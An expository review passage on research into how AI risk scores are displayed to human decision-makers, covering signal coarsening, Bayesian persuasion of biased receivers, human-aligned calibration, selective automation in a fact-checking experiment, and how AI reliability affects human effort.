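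Dreyfuss and Hoong used these data to estimate how each specialist would do with each cut. Their model would move 30% of specialists to the cut at 70 and 15% to the cut at 30. It predicts a further gain of 2.5 points, based on only ten decisions per person in each condition. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) registers a second experiment to test this forecast with 200 to 300 loan staff. Half would get personal cuts, a quarter the cut at 50, and a quarter the display that had done best on average. The case for personal cuts still rests on the forecast, because the registry entry gives an end date of June 2025 but no results, and a 2026 summary on Dreyfuss's website describes only the original experiment.

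### When the software would do better alone

Specialists reached 74% with the strongest display in the experiment, but they would have reached 82% by following the AI every time. Their impressions added nothing to the score, because the AI had seen everything in the application that they had. A bank that is free to automate such decisions should do so.

Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that lenders often cannot leave the decision to software. A lender is liable for unlawful discrimination, and a decision is easier to defend if a person can explain it. They also expect more occupations to resemble their experiment as AI systems gain access to the same data as the people they advise. When a bank must keep a person in charge, coarsening the signal recovers some of what the bank loses by doing so. But it works by getting her to follow the software more often, which makes it less clear that she is deciding.

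The same message can lead to worse decisions if the officer has useful information of her own. With the same four equally common scores, suppose an unbiased officer conducts an interview that gives the right answer 70% of the time, whatever the score. If she sees the full scores, she can ignore the interview at 0.2 and 0.8 and follow it at 0.4 and 0.6, which makes her right 75% of the time. If she sees only whether the score is above 0.5, she can't tell when to ignore the interview, and she is right 70% of the time. The coarser message lowers her accuracy by five percentage points, the same amount by which it raised the accuracy of the biased officer who had no extra information.

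Real loan officers may be somewhere in between. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in lending that suggests complete trust in AI is not the best policy. Dreyfuss and Hoong have said they are running experiments in which people have information the AI lacks, such as an interview. The benefit of coarsening may also depend on the task, since Agarwal and colleagues found none in fact-checking.

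### Persuading people who are not Bayesian

Misreading probabilities matters at least as much when the designer has his own aims. It changes which disclosure rule serves him best, and it can remove the guarantee that listening never leaves a decision-maker worse off.

de Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that the envelope method still works for a large class of mistakes. Later work calls these *systematic distortions*. In such a distortion, the decision-maker's belief may be wrong, but it depends only on the correct posterior and the prior. Grether's formula is an example, because the prior and the correct posterior together determine how strong the evidence is. The designer redraws the value curve by plotting his payoff at each correct posterior, given the mistaken belief that it produces. He can then draw the envelope as before, since the correct posteriors still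 average to the prior.

In the prosecutor example, he can get 600 of 1,000 defendants convicted when the judge reads his evidence correctly, although only 300 are guilty. If she overreacts to the evidence, with α = 2, she convicts once the correct probability of guilt reaches 0.40 instead of 0.5. The prosecutor can then get 758 defendants convicted, 458 of them innocent. The judge is right in only 54% of cases, but would have been right in 70% if she had ignored him and acquitted everyone.

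Now suppose the judge underreacts, with α = 0.5. She convicts only when the correct probability is at least 0.7, so the prosecutor has to run a better investigation. He gets 429 convictions, and she is right in 87% of cases, compared with 70% for a rational judge. Neglecting evidence can therefore protect a judge whose designer has different aims, even though it hurts an officer whose designer shares her aims.

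People may also choose inconsistently, even when their beliefs are correct. Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, tested for both departures from Bayesian rationality with 400 online workers. Each worker answered 20 questions about two urns, X and Y. Workers knew how likely the computer was to choose each urn and the mix of red and blue balls in each. For each question, they saw one ball from the chosen urn and guessed which urn it came from, earning 3 cents if correct.

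The prior probability of urn X was 0.4 for half of the workers and 0.2 for the others. Tang and Ho set the mixtures so that a red ball led to the same correct posteriors, from 0.2 to 0.9, in both groups. The groups behaved differently at the same posterior, and the share choosing X rose gradually, in an S-shape, as the posterior increased. Bayesian workers would have behaved alike in both groups and switched from Y to X at a posterior of 0.5.

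Tang and Ho fitted a model in which people pull their beliefs towards a reference point and then choose with some randomness. Its prediction error was less than half that of a model with rational workers, even after they allowed for some workers guessing at random. Part of the S-shape may come from differences between workers rather than inconsistency within each one. The loan specialists acted much more consistently on their stated beliefs, so randomness may matter less for experienced people.

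Gradual choices push a self-interested designer towards more honesty. In the simplest form of Tang and Ho's model, which leaves out the pull on beliefs, a judge who puts the probability of guilt at *p* convicts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(2*p* − 1))),

where a larger β means less randomness. Suppose β is 5. If the prosecutor aims for a posterior of 0.5, as he would with a rational judge, she convicts only half of the 600 defendants his evidence points to, and about 30% of all defendants. If he aims for 0.68, his evidence points to fewer people but persuades her far more often, and she convicts 38%. In Tang and Ho's data, a designer who wanted workers with the higher prior to choose urn X would also have done best by aiming for a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7.

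### When a calibrated score still misleads

The remedies so far remove detail from the score, but the score may also fit badly with what the person knows. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that a perfectly calibrated score can make good decisions very hard to find, even for someone whose own confidence is a sensible guide.

They assume that a reasonable person becomes more willing to approve when either the AI's score or her own confidence rises. Their proof uses a case with three levels of each, which the table below illustrates with numbers. The six combinations that occur are equally common, and each entry is the share of applicants who repay.

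| Officer's own confidence | Score 0.4 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.8 | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – | 20% |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – | 50% |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% | 60% |

The score is calibrated, since the entries in each column average to the number at the top. The officer's confidence is also informative, because repayment rises from 20% to 60% as her confidence increases. But when her confidence is high, applicants who score 0.4 repay far more often than those who score 0.5. To be right 80% of the time, she would have to approve applicants with the lower score and refuse those with the higher one. If she never lets a higher score or greater confidence count against an applicant, she can be right at most 70% of the time.

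The problem is that the score is calibrated on average over all her levels of confidence but not within each level. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score *human-aligned* if a higher score and greater confidence never go with a lower chance of repayment. They prove that with such a score, one of the reasonable policies is the best possible. When alignment is imperfect, the loss is at most proportional to the size of the violation.

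One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the table, the software would show 0.8 or 0.2 according to the entry for each combination, and the officer could reach 80% by approving high scores. However, the software would need her confidence level before it displayed a score, and the designer would need enough past cases at every level. Multicalibration adds information from the user, unlike Dreyfuss and Hoong's single cut, which discards information to suit her.

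Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in existing data from 471 people who did four tasks with AI help: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. The score was almost perfectly aligned only for the cities, which was the only task where people with the AI did better than the AI alone. This is weak evidence that alignment was the reason, because there were only four tasks and they differ in many other ways. The researchers also urge caution.

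Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment with 703 people, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw a perfectly calibrated AI estimate and could change the guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, the share who switched to the best guess was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group.

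The groups also saw cards that misled them in different ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the score. A fourth group allows a cleaner test because its players saw cards biased in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but with AI estimates that the researchers had multicalibrated using data from 302 other players. Multicalibration cut the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for an improvement was strong among players whose first guess had been the best one and weak among the rest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with more calibration data and finer adjustments, which would remove more of the misalignment.

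## Measuring how people use a score, and when to leave them out

The remedies in the last section assume a theory of how people make mistakes. A designer can instead measure how often people decide correctly at each score. Agarwal and colleagues show how to use these measurements to choose what to show people and which cases to decide without them.

### The accuracy curve

Suppose a person sees a calibrated probability *x* that a statement is true, adds whatever she knows or can find out, and answers "true" or "false". Agarwal and colleagues define *V*(*x*) as the chance that she answers correctly, so *V* is a value curve for a designer who wants correct decisions. They call *V* a *sufficient statistic* because a designer who knows *V* and how often the AI produces each score needs no other facts about the people he advises. *V* already includes the effects of their knowledge, biases and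 effort.

Two loan officers from the last section have simple curves. Their software gave four scores, all equally common. One officer was over-cautious and approved loans only at scores of 0.7 or above. The other read the scores correctly and also interviewed applicants, and the interviews were right 70% of the time.

| Chance of a correct decision | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 | Average |
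|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Over-cautious officer | 80% | 60% | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| Officer with an interview | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 75% |

If the bank reveals only whether a score is above 0.5, the officers in effect see a score of 0.3 or 0.7. Each officer is right 70% of the time at either value, which is why the coarse message helped the first officer and hurt the second.

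Since disclosure can only make scores less precise, the probabilities that people see must form a *mean-preserving contraction* of the AI's own scores, which means that they have the same average but lie closer together. This is the reverse of the mean-preserving spread described earlier. If *F* is the distribution of the AI's scores and *G* the distribution of the probabilities people see, the designer's problem is to

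maximise ∫ *V*(*x*) d*G*(*x*) over all mean-preserving contractions *G* of *F*.

Showing every score makes *G* the same as *F*. Showing nothing leaves everybody with the average score.

If the designer can also automate decisions, he has to compare people with the AI. An AI with a calibrated score of *x* is right with probability *x* if it answers "true" and 1 − *x* if it answers "false", so its best accuracy is max{*x*, 1 − *x*}. The designer should leave a case to a person if *V*(*x*) is at least that high and automate it otherwise. In his problem, he replaces *V*(*x*) with

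*W*(*x*) = max{*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}.

The bank would take the applicants at 0.6 away from the over-cautious officer, which raises accuracy to 70%, as the coarse message did. It would take no applicants away from the interviewer.

A rational person who only wants to be right can always copy the AI, so her curve never falls below max{*x*, 1 − *x*}. Automation therefore improves accuracy only when people use the score badly or, like the caseworker in Xu's model, want something other than accuracy.

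### What the shape of the curve implies

If *V* is convex, merging scores cannot raise average accuracy, so the designer should show the exact score in every case he leaves to a person. The interviewer's curve is an example, flat at 70% between scores of 0.3 and 0.7 and rising on both sides. A convex curve can still fall below the AI's own accuracy at some scores, and the designer should automate those cases.

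For other curves, pooling some scores improves accuracy. Suppose a person distrusts the strongest scores most, so that she is right 80% of the time at a score of 0.8, 86% at 0.9 and only 88% at 1.0. If scores of 0.8 and 1.0 are equally common, she averages 84% when she sees them separately and 86% when she sees 0.9 for both. The designer should pool high scores together, pool low scores together, and reveal the moderate ones. Pooling is useful only if a person has to decide, because the AI alone would be right 90% of the time on these cases.

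Suppose a fact-checker looks a statement up only when the score is close to 0.5, and is then right 85% of the time. At 0.4 and 0.6 she follows the AI and is right 60% of the time. Pooling these two scores into a message of 0.5 makes her check, which raises her accuracy to 85%. Pooling 0.05 with 0.95 would be a mistake, because she is already right 95% of the time by following those scores. The designer should therefore pool only the middle scores and show her the extreme ones unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if the method applies to Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who did worse with a better AI, they must have had a non-convex curve.

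### When the probability is all that matters

The method assumes that a message affects a person's accuracy only through the probability *x* it implies. Wording can therefore have no effect of its own, so "likely true" must lead to the same accuracy as the number it stands for. A score of 0.7 must also lead to the same accuracy as a message that the score is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for a rational person whose own information is independent of the AI's, conditional on the truth. It still holds if she adjusts her effort to the score or misweights evidence as in Grether's formula. A designer can therefore use the method without knowing which description fits.

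It generally fails if the person and the AI have overlapping information. In the extreme case, she has exactly the same information as the AI. When the AI reports a score of 0.5, she has nothing to add and is right half the time. When it reports that its score is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, she can tell which from her own information and is always right. Both messages imply a probability of 0.5, so *V*(0.5) has no single value.

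### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in two stages on Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and 65% were. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probability estimates. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers recalibrated its scores and told participants that the scores were calibrated.

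In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's score in view (45,030 judgements in total). They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have reached by copying the AI. But at a score of 0.5, where the AI is no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time, while at scores below 0.33 and above 0.69 they did worse than the AI.

The estimated curve was close to convex, so the best design shows people the exact score when it is between 0.33 and 0.69 and automates all other cases. Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict how well this design and four alternatives would do. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky amended the analysis plan in the trial's registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), on 30 August 2024. In September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each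 design.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases; people see the score for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides clear cases; people get no advice on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

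In the two designs with automation, the figures combine people's accuracy on the cases they received with the AI's accuracy on the others.

The first design beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and people who saw every score by 2.6 points, so people and the AI each contributed something. But once the AI had taken the clear cases, advice added almost nothing. The best design without advice automates slightly more cases, those with scores below about 0.39 or above 0.68, and tells people only that 57% of the remaining statements are true. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the first design's, because *V* is nearly flat over the scores left to people, and they do about as well with the average score as with the exact one.

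The three-level signal divides the scores at 0.40 and 0.68, and a real system could show the levels as red, yellow and green. In the experiment, people saw the average score in each band, which was 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81, and did as well as with exact scores. The experiment therefore supports full disclosure mainly by showing that coarser messages brought no gain, and a designer who prefers three colours has little reason to switch to exact scores.

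### How well the predictions held up

The three-level signal was a demanding test of the curve because nobody in the first stage had seen a pooled score. The curve predicted accuracies of 73% in the lowest band and 79% in the highest, and people reached 73% and 78%. Earlier methods for dividing cases between people and machines usually assume that people's accuracy on a case stays the same whatever else the system does. That assumption, applied to the answers people gave without AI, would have predicted 61% and 74% for these bands.

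The largest prediction error was for people working without AI, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. Statements that were easy for GPT-4o were probably a little easier for people too, so the two sources of information were not fully independent. The correlation between people's unaided estimates and the AI's scores was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this overlap would not change the best design. Even if a person's accuracy depends on the whole range of scores behind a message rather than just their average, full disclosure remains best as long as less precise messages never help, and there is no evidence in their data that such messages do.

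People also did 1.2 points worse with the full score in the second stage than in the first. This gap is not evidence against the assumption, because people saw the same message in both stages. Those in the second stage judged more statements and worked faster.

Exaggerating a score that people underuse may improve their decisions only until they adjust to the exaggeration. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI displayed 1 for every score of 0.75 or more and 0 for every score of 0.32 or less, with smaller distortions in between. They predicted 73.5% accuracy with honest scores. With exaggerated scores, accuracy would be 74.7% if people kept reacting as they had to honest ones, but would fall to 73.3% once people learned what the displayed numbers meant, because the exaggeration would then only remove information.

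Tailoring the design to different groups of people is predicted to help little in this task. Agarwal and colleagues split participants by comprehension, performance, effort and overconfidence, and recalculated the best design for each group. The predicted gain was never more than about half a percentage point. Dreyfuss and Hoong forecast a larger gain for their loan specialists, whose best cutoffs varied widely.

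### Too much faith in themselves

The curve shows that people gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, but not whether they distrusted the AI or trusted themselves too much. Suppose true and false statements are equally common. The AI gives a statement a score of 0.8, and a person then finds evidence against it that is three times as likely to turn up if the statement is false as if it is true. A rational person would put the chance that the statement is true at 0.57 and answer "true".

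In Grether's formula, both pieces of evidence should have an exponent of 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that their participants used about 0.8 for the AI's evidence and 1.6 for their own, which would lower the answer to 0.34. They compare this with a 2023 study of professional radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, which estimated exponents of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologists' own information, giving an answer of 0.36. Both groups would wrongly answer "false", the participants mainly because they gave their own information too much weight and the radiologists mainly because they gave the AI too little.

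Participants' reports also point to overconfidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. They did not preregister this analysis, and two studies with different tasks are not enough to settle the matter.

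The distinction matters for training but not for the choice of design, which depends only on *V*. These fact-checkers needed to learn how unreliable their own searches were. Telling them how reliable the AI is would do little, because they already gave it nearly the right weight.

Another design would ask people for their estimates and let a statistical model combine them with the AI's scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that such a model would be right 75.3% of the time, barely above the 74.9% for selective automation. Selective automation is also simpler and gives people no reason to misreport what they think.

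### A better AI

*V* describes people, so a designer can keep the curve and swap in a newer model's scores. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements. The accuracies below are predictions, since nobody repeated the experiment with people.

| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
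| People decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix of the two | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the newer model, people are still assigned about one statement in seven, but they add less than half a percentage point. Their advantage is small because most of these statements have scores near the edges of the interval where people do better than the AI. If a person had to make every decision, people who saw Sol's score would do more than three points worse than the AI alone, whereas with GPT-4o they did slightly better.

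These figures may understate the newer model's lead. Of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers examined, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. Holding the curve fixed may also overstate people's accuracy. Participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they had information it lacked. Sol searches too, and the statements it remains unsure about afterward are probably harder for a person with Google than the ones that left GPT-4o unsure, so 62% may be too high for a score of 0.5.

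### Why coarsening helped loan specialists but not fact-checkers

A yes-or-no message with a well-chosen cutoff worked better than the exact score in the loan experiment, but a coarser signal brought no gain in fact-checking. The most important difference between the two cases seems to be what people knew.

The loan specialists' own impressions added no information to the AI's score, so a message that got them to follow the AI more often was bound to help. The fact-checkers could find things that GPT-4o did not know, and they would have lost some of that advantage if they had followed it more often on uncertain statements.

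Agarwal and colleagues' data support this explanation. They recalculated the best design for a designer who wants people to agree with the AI as often as possible, which is a sensible aim when people have nothing to add. The curve for agreement was not convex, and the best signal had two messages, with a cutoff at about 0.52, close to the one that worked for loans. The best design for the same participants would therefore be a coarse message or an exact score, depending on whether their disagreements with the AI improved decisions.

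The two theories also make different assumptions, and neither set implies the other. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that a stronger signal never makes a person less willing to approve, but they allow her information to overlap with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues allow any response to the score, but assume that accuracy depends only on the probability a message implies. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that this second assumption fails in their loan experiment because of the overlap, and they suspect that it fails in medical diagnosis, child protection and the courts for the same reason. A bank whose staff have information that overlaps with the AI's could not safely use a *V* measured with exact scores to predict how they would react to a coarse message.

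The experiments differ in other ways. The loan specialists had years of experience, while the fact-checkers were members of the public. The loan software displayed "Yes" or "No" with a cutoff, which sounds like a recommendation, whereas every message in the fact-checking study was a probability. Wording alone cannot explain the gain for loans, since the cuts at 30 and 70 used the same words and did not help, but it may have contributed. The second stage of the fact-checking experiment also did not include a two-message signal. The overlap is the most likely explanation, but it can't be established until someone varies the overlap while holding the task and the participants fixed.

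Before choosing a display, a designer can check how much people's information overlaps with the AI's. This requires past cases in which people recorded a judgement without AI. If those judgements help predict the outcome among cases with the same score, people know something the AI does not, and the designer should be wary of a message that makes them defer to it. If the judgements don't help, the designer should automate the decision if possible and coarsen the score otherwise.

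### Learning from people's responses

Agarwal and colleagues ran a separate experiment to measure how people respond, but a system already in use could learn this from the decisions people make with it. Nobody can observe what a person would decide about the same case both with and without advice, so *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) treats showing advice like giving a medical treatment and estimates its average effect on accuracy for each kind of case. The best rule is to show advice only where the effect is positive, giving priority to the largest effects if advice can be shown in only a limited number of cases. The estimates are reliable only if the people who saw advice are comparable to those who did not.

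Other researchers study designers who have their own aims and learn as they go. Li and Lin (2025) report in *Learning to Design Information* that Castiglioni and colleagues (2020) studied a designer who does not know what the decision-maker wants, and that Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021) studied one who does not know the prior. Researchers judge such methods by their *regret*, the total payoff the designer loses over *T* interactions compared with a designer who knew the missing fact from the start. If regret grows much more slowly than *T*, the average loss per interaction shrinks towards zero.

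Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, suppose that the missing fact is how strongly a person reacts to evidence. Her belief after a message is

α × correct posterior + (1 − α) × prior,

where α is 1 for a rational person and 0 for someone who ignores the message. The designer never sees her belief, only what she does.

Their example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about fraud. Suppose 25% of orders are fraudulent, and a merchant asks for extra verification only if she puts the chance of fraud at 0.6 or more. If α is 0.7, a warning leads her to ask for verification only when at least 75% of the orders with warnings are fraudulent, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 is 0.6. To get as many verifications as possible, the marketplace should warn about every fraudulent order and add warnings on legitimate orders until 75% of the orders with warnings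 are fraudulent. It then issues warnings on a third of all orders.

The marketplace has to find the 75% threshold by trial and error, and falling just below it is much worse than landing just above it. If 76% of its warnings are correct, it gets verifications on 32.9% of orders instead of 33.3%. If only 74% are correct, the merchant ignores every warning. So the marketplace should start with very reliable warnings and weaken them in small steps. When the merchant first ignores a warning, the marketplace knows that α lies between its last two guesses. It goes back to the one that worked and squares the step size before continuing. The steps shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, and after five squarings they are below one in a million.

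Pan and colleagues prove that the regret of this method grows extremely slowly, in proportion to log log *T*, and that no method can make it grow more slowly. Ordinary binary search, which halves the range of possible values each time, has a guarantee proportional to log *T*. A more elaborate version of their method achieves the log log *T* rate with any finite number of states and actions.

These guarantees require α to stay fixed and the merchant to respond consistently. The workers in Tang and Ho's experiment responded inconsistently, and we could infer little from one warning that people like them ignored. Pan and colleagues leave such noisy behaviour as an open problem. They do show that warnings never make the merchant worse off. She reacts too weakly to evidence, so any warning that changes her action would also have changed a rational person's.

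In Li and Lin's model, the designer does not know the decision-maker's prior, which may be wrong, and the decision-maker may try to mislead the designer about it. They describe a platform that charges a business for each use of a language model. The platform knows how likely the model is to handle a request and advises the business whether to go ahead. The business might turn down some worthwhile requests to seem sceptical and get more informative advice later.

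Li and Lin's method discourages this by making the platform wait a fixed number of periods before using her response to a recommendation to change the rule. If she cares less about the distant future than about the present, she loses more now by misleading the platform than she gains later. The exception is when the immediate loss is tiny, but then the error in the platform's estimate is also small. Once the estimate is good enough, the platform makes its recommendations slightly more persuasive than the estimate requires, because otherwise a small error could lead her to reject them all. Regret grows at most in proportion to (log *T*)², whether the method is compared with the best fixed rule or with the best plan that may change over time. The proof assumes that the customer is less patient than the platform.

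Both methods protect the designer's payoff. A vendor that earns a fee on every loan could use them to learn how many bad applicants it can recommend before loan officers stop following its advice.

People also learn, so a curve measured on beginners may be a poor guide to people who have used a system for years. In the fact-checking experiment, participants became faster with practice but hardly more accurate, so a single curve described them well. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) studies how quickly a person can find the best way to combine her own confidence with the AI's if she learns the outcome after every decision. The difficulty depends on how many levels of confidence she and the AI can each express, unless the AI's confidence is perfectly human-aligned in the sense that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez introduced.

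## How advice changes the effort people put in

The accuracy curve that Agarwal and colleagues measured includes the effect of advice on effort, but does not separate it from other effects. Their fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was confident about it. Saving time on clear cases is usually sensible, but it can make decisions worse because the person who skips a check saves effort, while someone else may be harmed by her mistakes.

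### A check at a fixed price

Suppose the loan officer can phone an applicant's employer, and a call always reveals whether the applicant would repay. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, and making a call reduces her payoff by 0.2. If the probability of repayment is *p*, her chance of deciding correctly without a call is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. A call is worthwhile only if that chance is below 0.8, so she calls when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8.

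| Scores the officer sees | Calls per 1,000 applicants | Correct decisions | Her payoff after the cost of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior is 0.6) | 1,000 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.9 for a half, 0.3 for the rest | 500 | 95% | 0.85 |
| 0.9 for five-eighths, 0.1 for the rest | 0 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 1 or 0, always correct | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

Each row gives her more information than the one above it. Her own payoff rises each time, as Blackwell's theorem implies, because calling is one of the actions she can choose. But her accuracy falls by ten percentage points before it recovers. A bank that pays for bad loans but not for the calls would prefer no software to either imperfect score.

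Dell'Acqua uses a fixed cost like this to prove that a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions. In his model, the person is always right when the AI is useless, because she always checks, and when it is perfect, because she doesn't need to. Accuracy is lower in between. Distrust helps because it leads to more checking. If the officer gave the scores half their proper weight, she would read 0.9 as 0.79, phone about those applicants too, and be right every time. This result depends on checks that never fail.

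### Who decides, and how reliable the AI should be

In Dell'Acqua's model, the person makes the decision. Athey and colleagues let an organisation choose whether a worker or an AI has the final say, for example over a truck's route or a job applicant. There are several options, and at first nobody knows which is which. The option best for the organisation is worth *B* to it and *βb* to the worker. The option best for the worker is worth *b* to her and *αB* to the organisation. Both *α* and *β* are at most 1, and higher values mean the two sides' aims are closer. Some options are so bad that doing nothing, which is worth 0, is better than choosing blindly.

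The organisation first assigns authority. The worker then chooses her effort *e*, the probability that she finds out what the options are worth. Her effort has a cost *g*(*e*) that rises ever more steeply. The AI finds out with probability *E* at no extra cost. The one without authority reports what it has learned, and the other decides.

If the worker has authority, she picks her own favourite when her search succeeds and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation, if it has one. If the AI has authority, her search matters only when the AI fails. She increases her effort until its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit, so

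*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *Eβ*)*b* if the worker decides,

*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b* if the AI decides.

Since *β* is at most 1, she works at least as hard when she has authority. In both cases, she works less as the AI becomes more reliable.

The table shows the results for *α* = 0.9, *β* = 0.5, *b* = 1 and an effort cost of *e*²/2, with the organisation's best option worth 100 to it.

| AI's reliability *E* | Effort if the AI decides | Organisation's payoff | Effort if the worker decides | Organisation's payoff |
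|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 40% | 60% | 72 | 80% | 80 |
| 80% | 20% | 84 | 60% | 86 |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 53% | 92 |

Using an AI is better than having none only if it is more than about 89% reliable, and at that level it should make the decision itself. An organisation whose best available AI was 80% reliable would do better not to use it.

These numbers depend on the worker being extremely diligent when she has no AI. If *b* were 0.5, she would find the answer only half the time on her own, and every improvement in the AI would help the organisation. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that the organisation always wants a more reliable AI if the worker's aims differ enough from its own, or if her effort responds weakly enough to the AI's reliability.

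They also find that an organisation may want a biased AI. When the worker decides in the second row of the table, her effort is 80%. It would rise to 90% if half of the AI's recommendations were for an option worth 90 to the organisation and nothing to her, because she would want to avoid depending on the AI. The organisation's payoff would rise from 80 to about 85. Athey and colleagues call this an *antagonistic* AI. Their model leaves out pay, though, and an employer that could reward workers for what they discover might not need to antagonise them.

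### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested his model with 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through a freelancing website at their usual hourly rates. Each decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a software engineering job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

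He randomly gave each recruiter no AI, a worse AI that was right about 75% of the time, a better one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They all judged four applications without AI, and those with an AI then judged eight more using it. Recruiters learned after each of these applications whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, leave out 19 people who failed an attention check, and are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

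| AI | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| Worse | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| Better | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The difference in time between the worse and better AIs is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the worse AI made correct decisions only one percentage point more often than those with the better AI, a gap that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.52). Weighting answers by the recruiter's confidence makes the gap clearer, but it is still only borderline statistically significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

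The time recruiters spent does not fit the model well either. If a good AI makes people put in less effort, recruiters who had one should have spent less time than those with no AI, but the difference was only about a second and not statistically significant. Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 50% more time than those with none, though they did not open significantly more sections of each application. A visibly fallible AI seems to have made people more careful than they would have been without one, which the model does not predict.

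Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time by itself, so the recruiters who used it lost about ten percentage points by overriding it. They would have done better by paying less attention and following every recommendation. The instructions also described the two AIs in different words as well as different numbers. For example, they said the better one had made "a few mistakes" and the worse one "some mistakes", so it is unclear whether recruiters were reacting to the wording or the numbers. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

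Most of the benefit of the worse AI came from experienced recruiters. They also gained less from the perfect AI than inexperienced recruiters did, because they tended to rely more on their own judgement.

### Why two outcomes are usually safe

The officer who phoned employers had only one kind of check available, at a fixed cost. In models of *rational inattention*, which began with the economist Christopher Sims, a person chooses how much to find out, and learning more costs more. These models usually measure her uncertainty with Shannon entropy, which is highest when all states are equally likely and zero when she is certain. The cost of a check is proportional to how much it reduces her uncertainty on average.

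Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, apply this to a decision with two states and two actions, where both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Without AI, the person investigates until she reaches a level of confidence that depends only on how much effort attention takes. If that level is 80%, the loan officer is right 80% of the time without a score. With scores of 0.9 and 0.3, she accepts the 0.9 without investigating and investigates the low scorers until she is 80% sure, so she is right 85% of the time. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, she investigates nobody and is right 90% of the time. Her accuracy rises at each step, while that of the officer with the telephone fell, because she stops investigating only when the score has made her at least as sure as an investigation would have.

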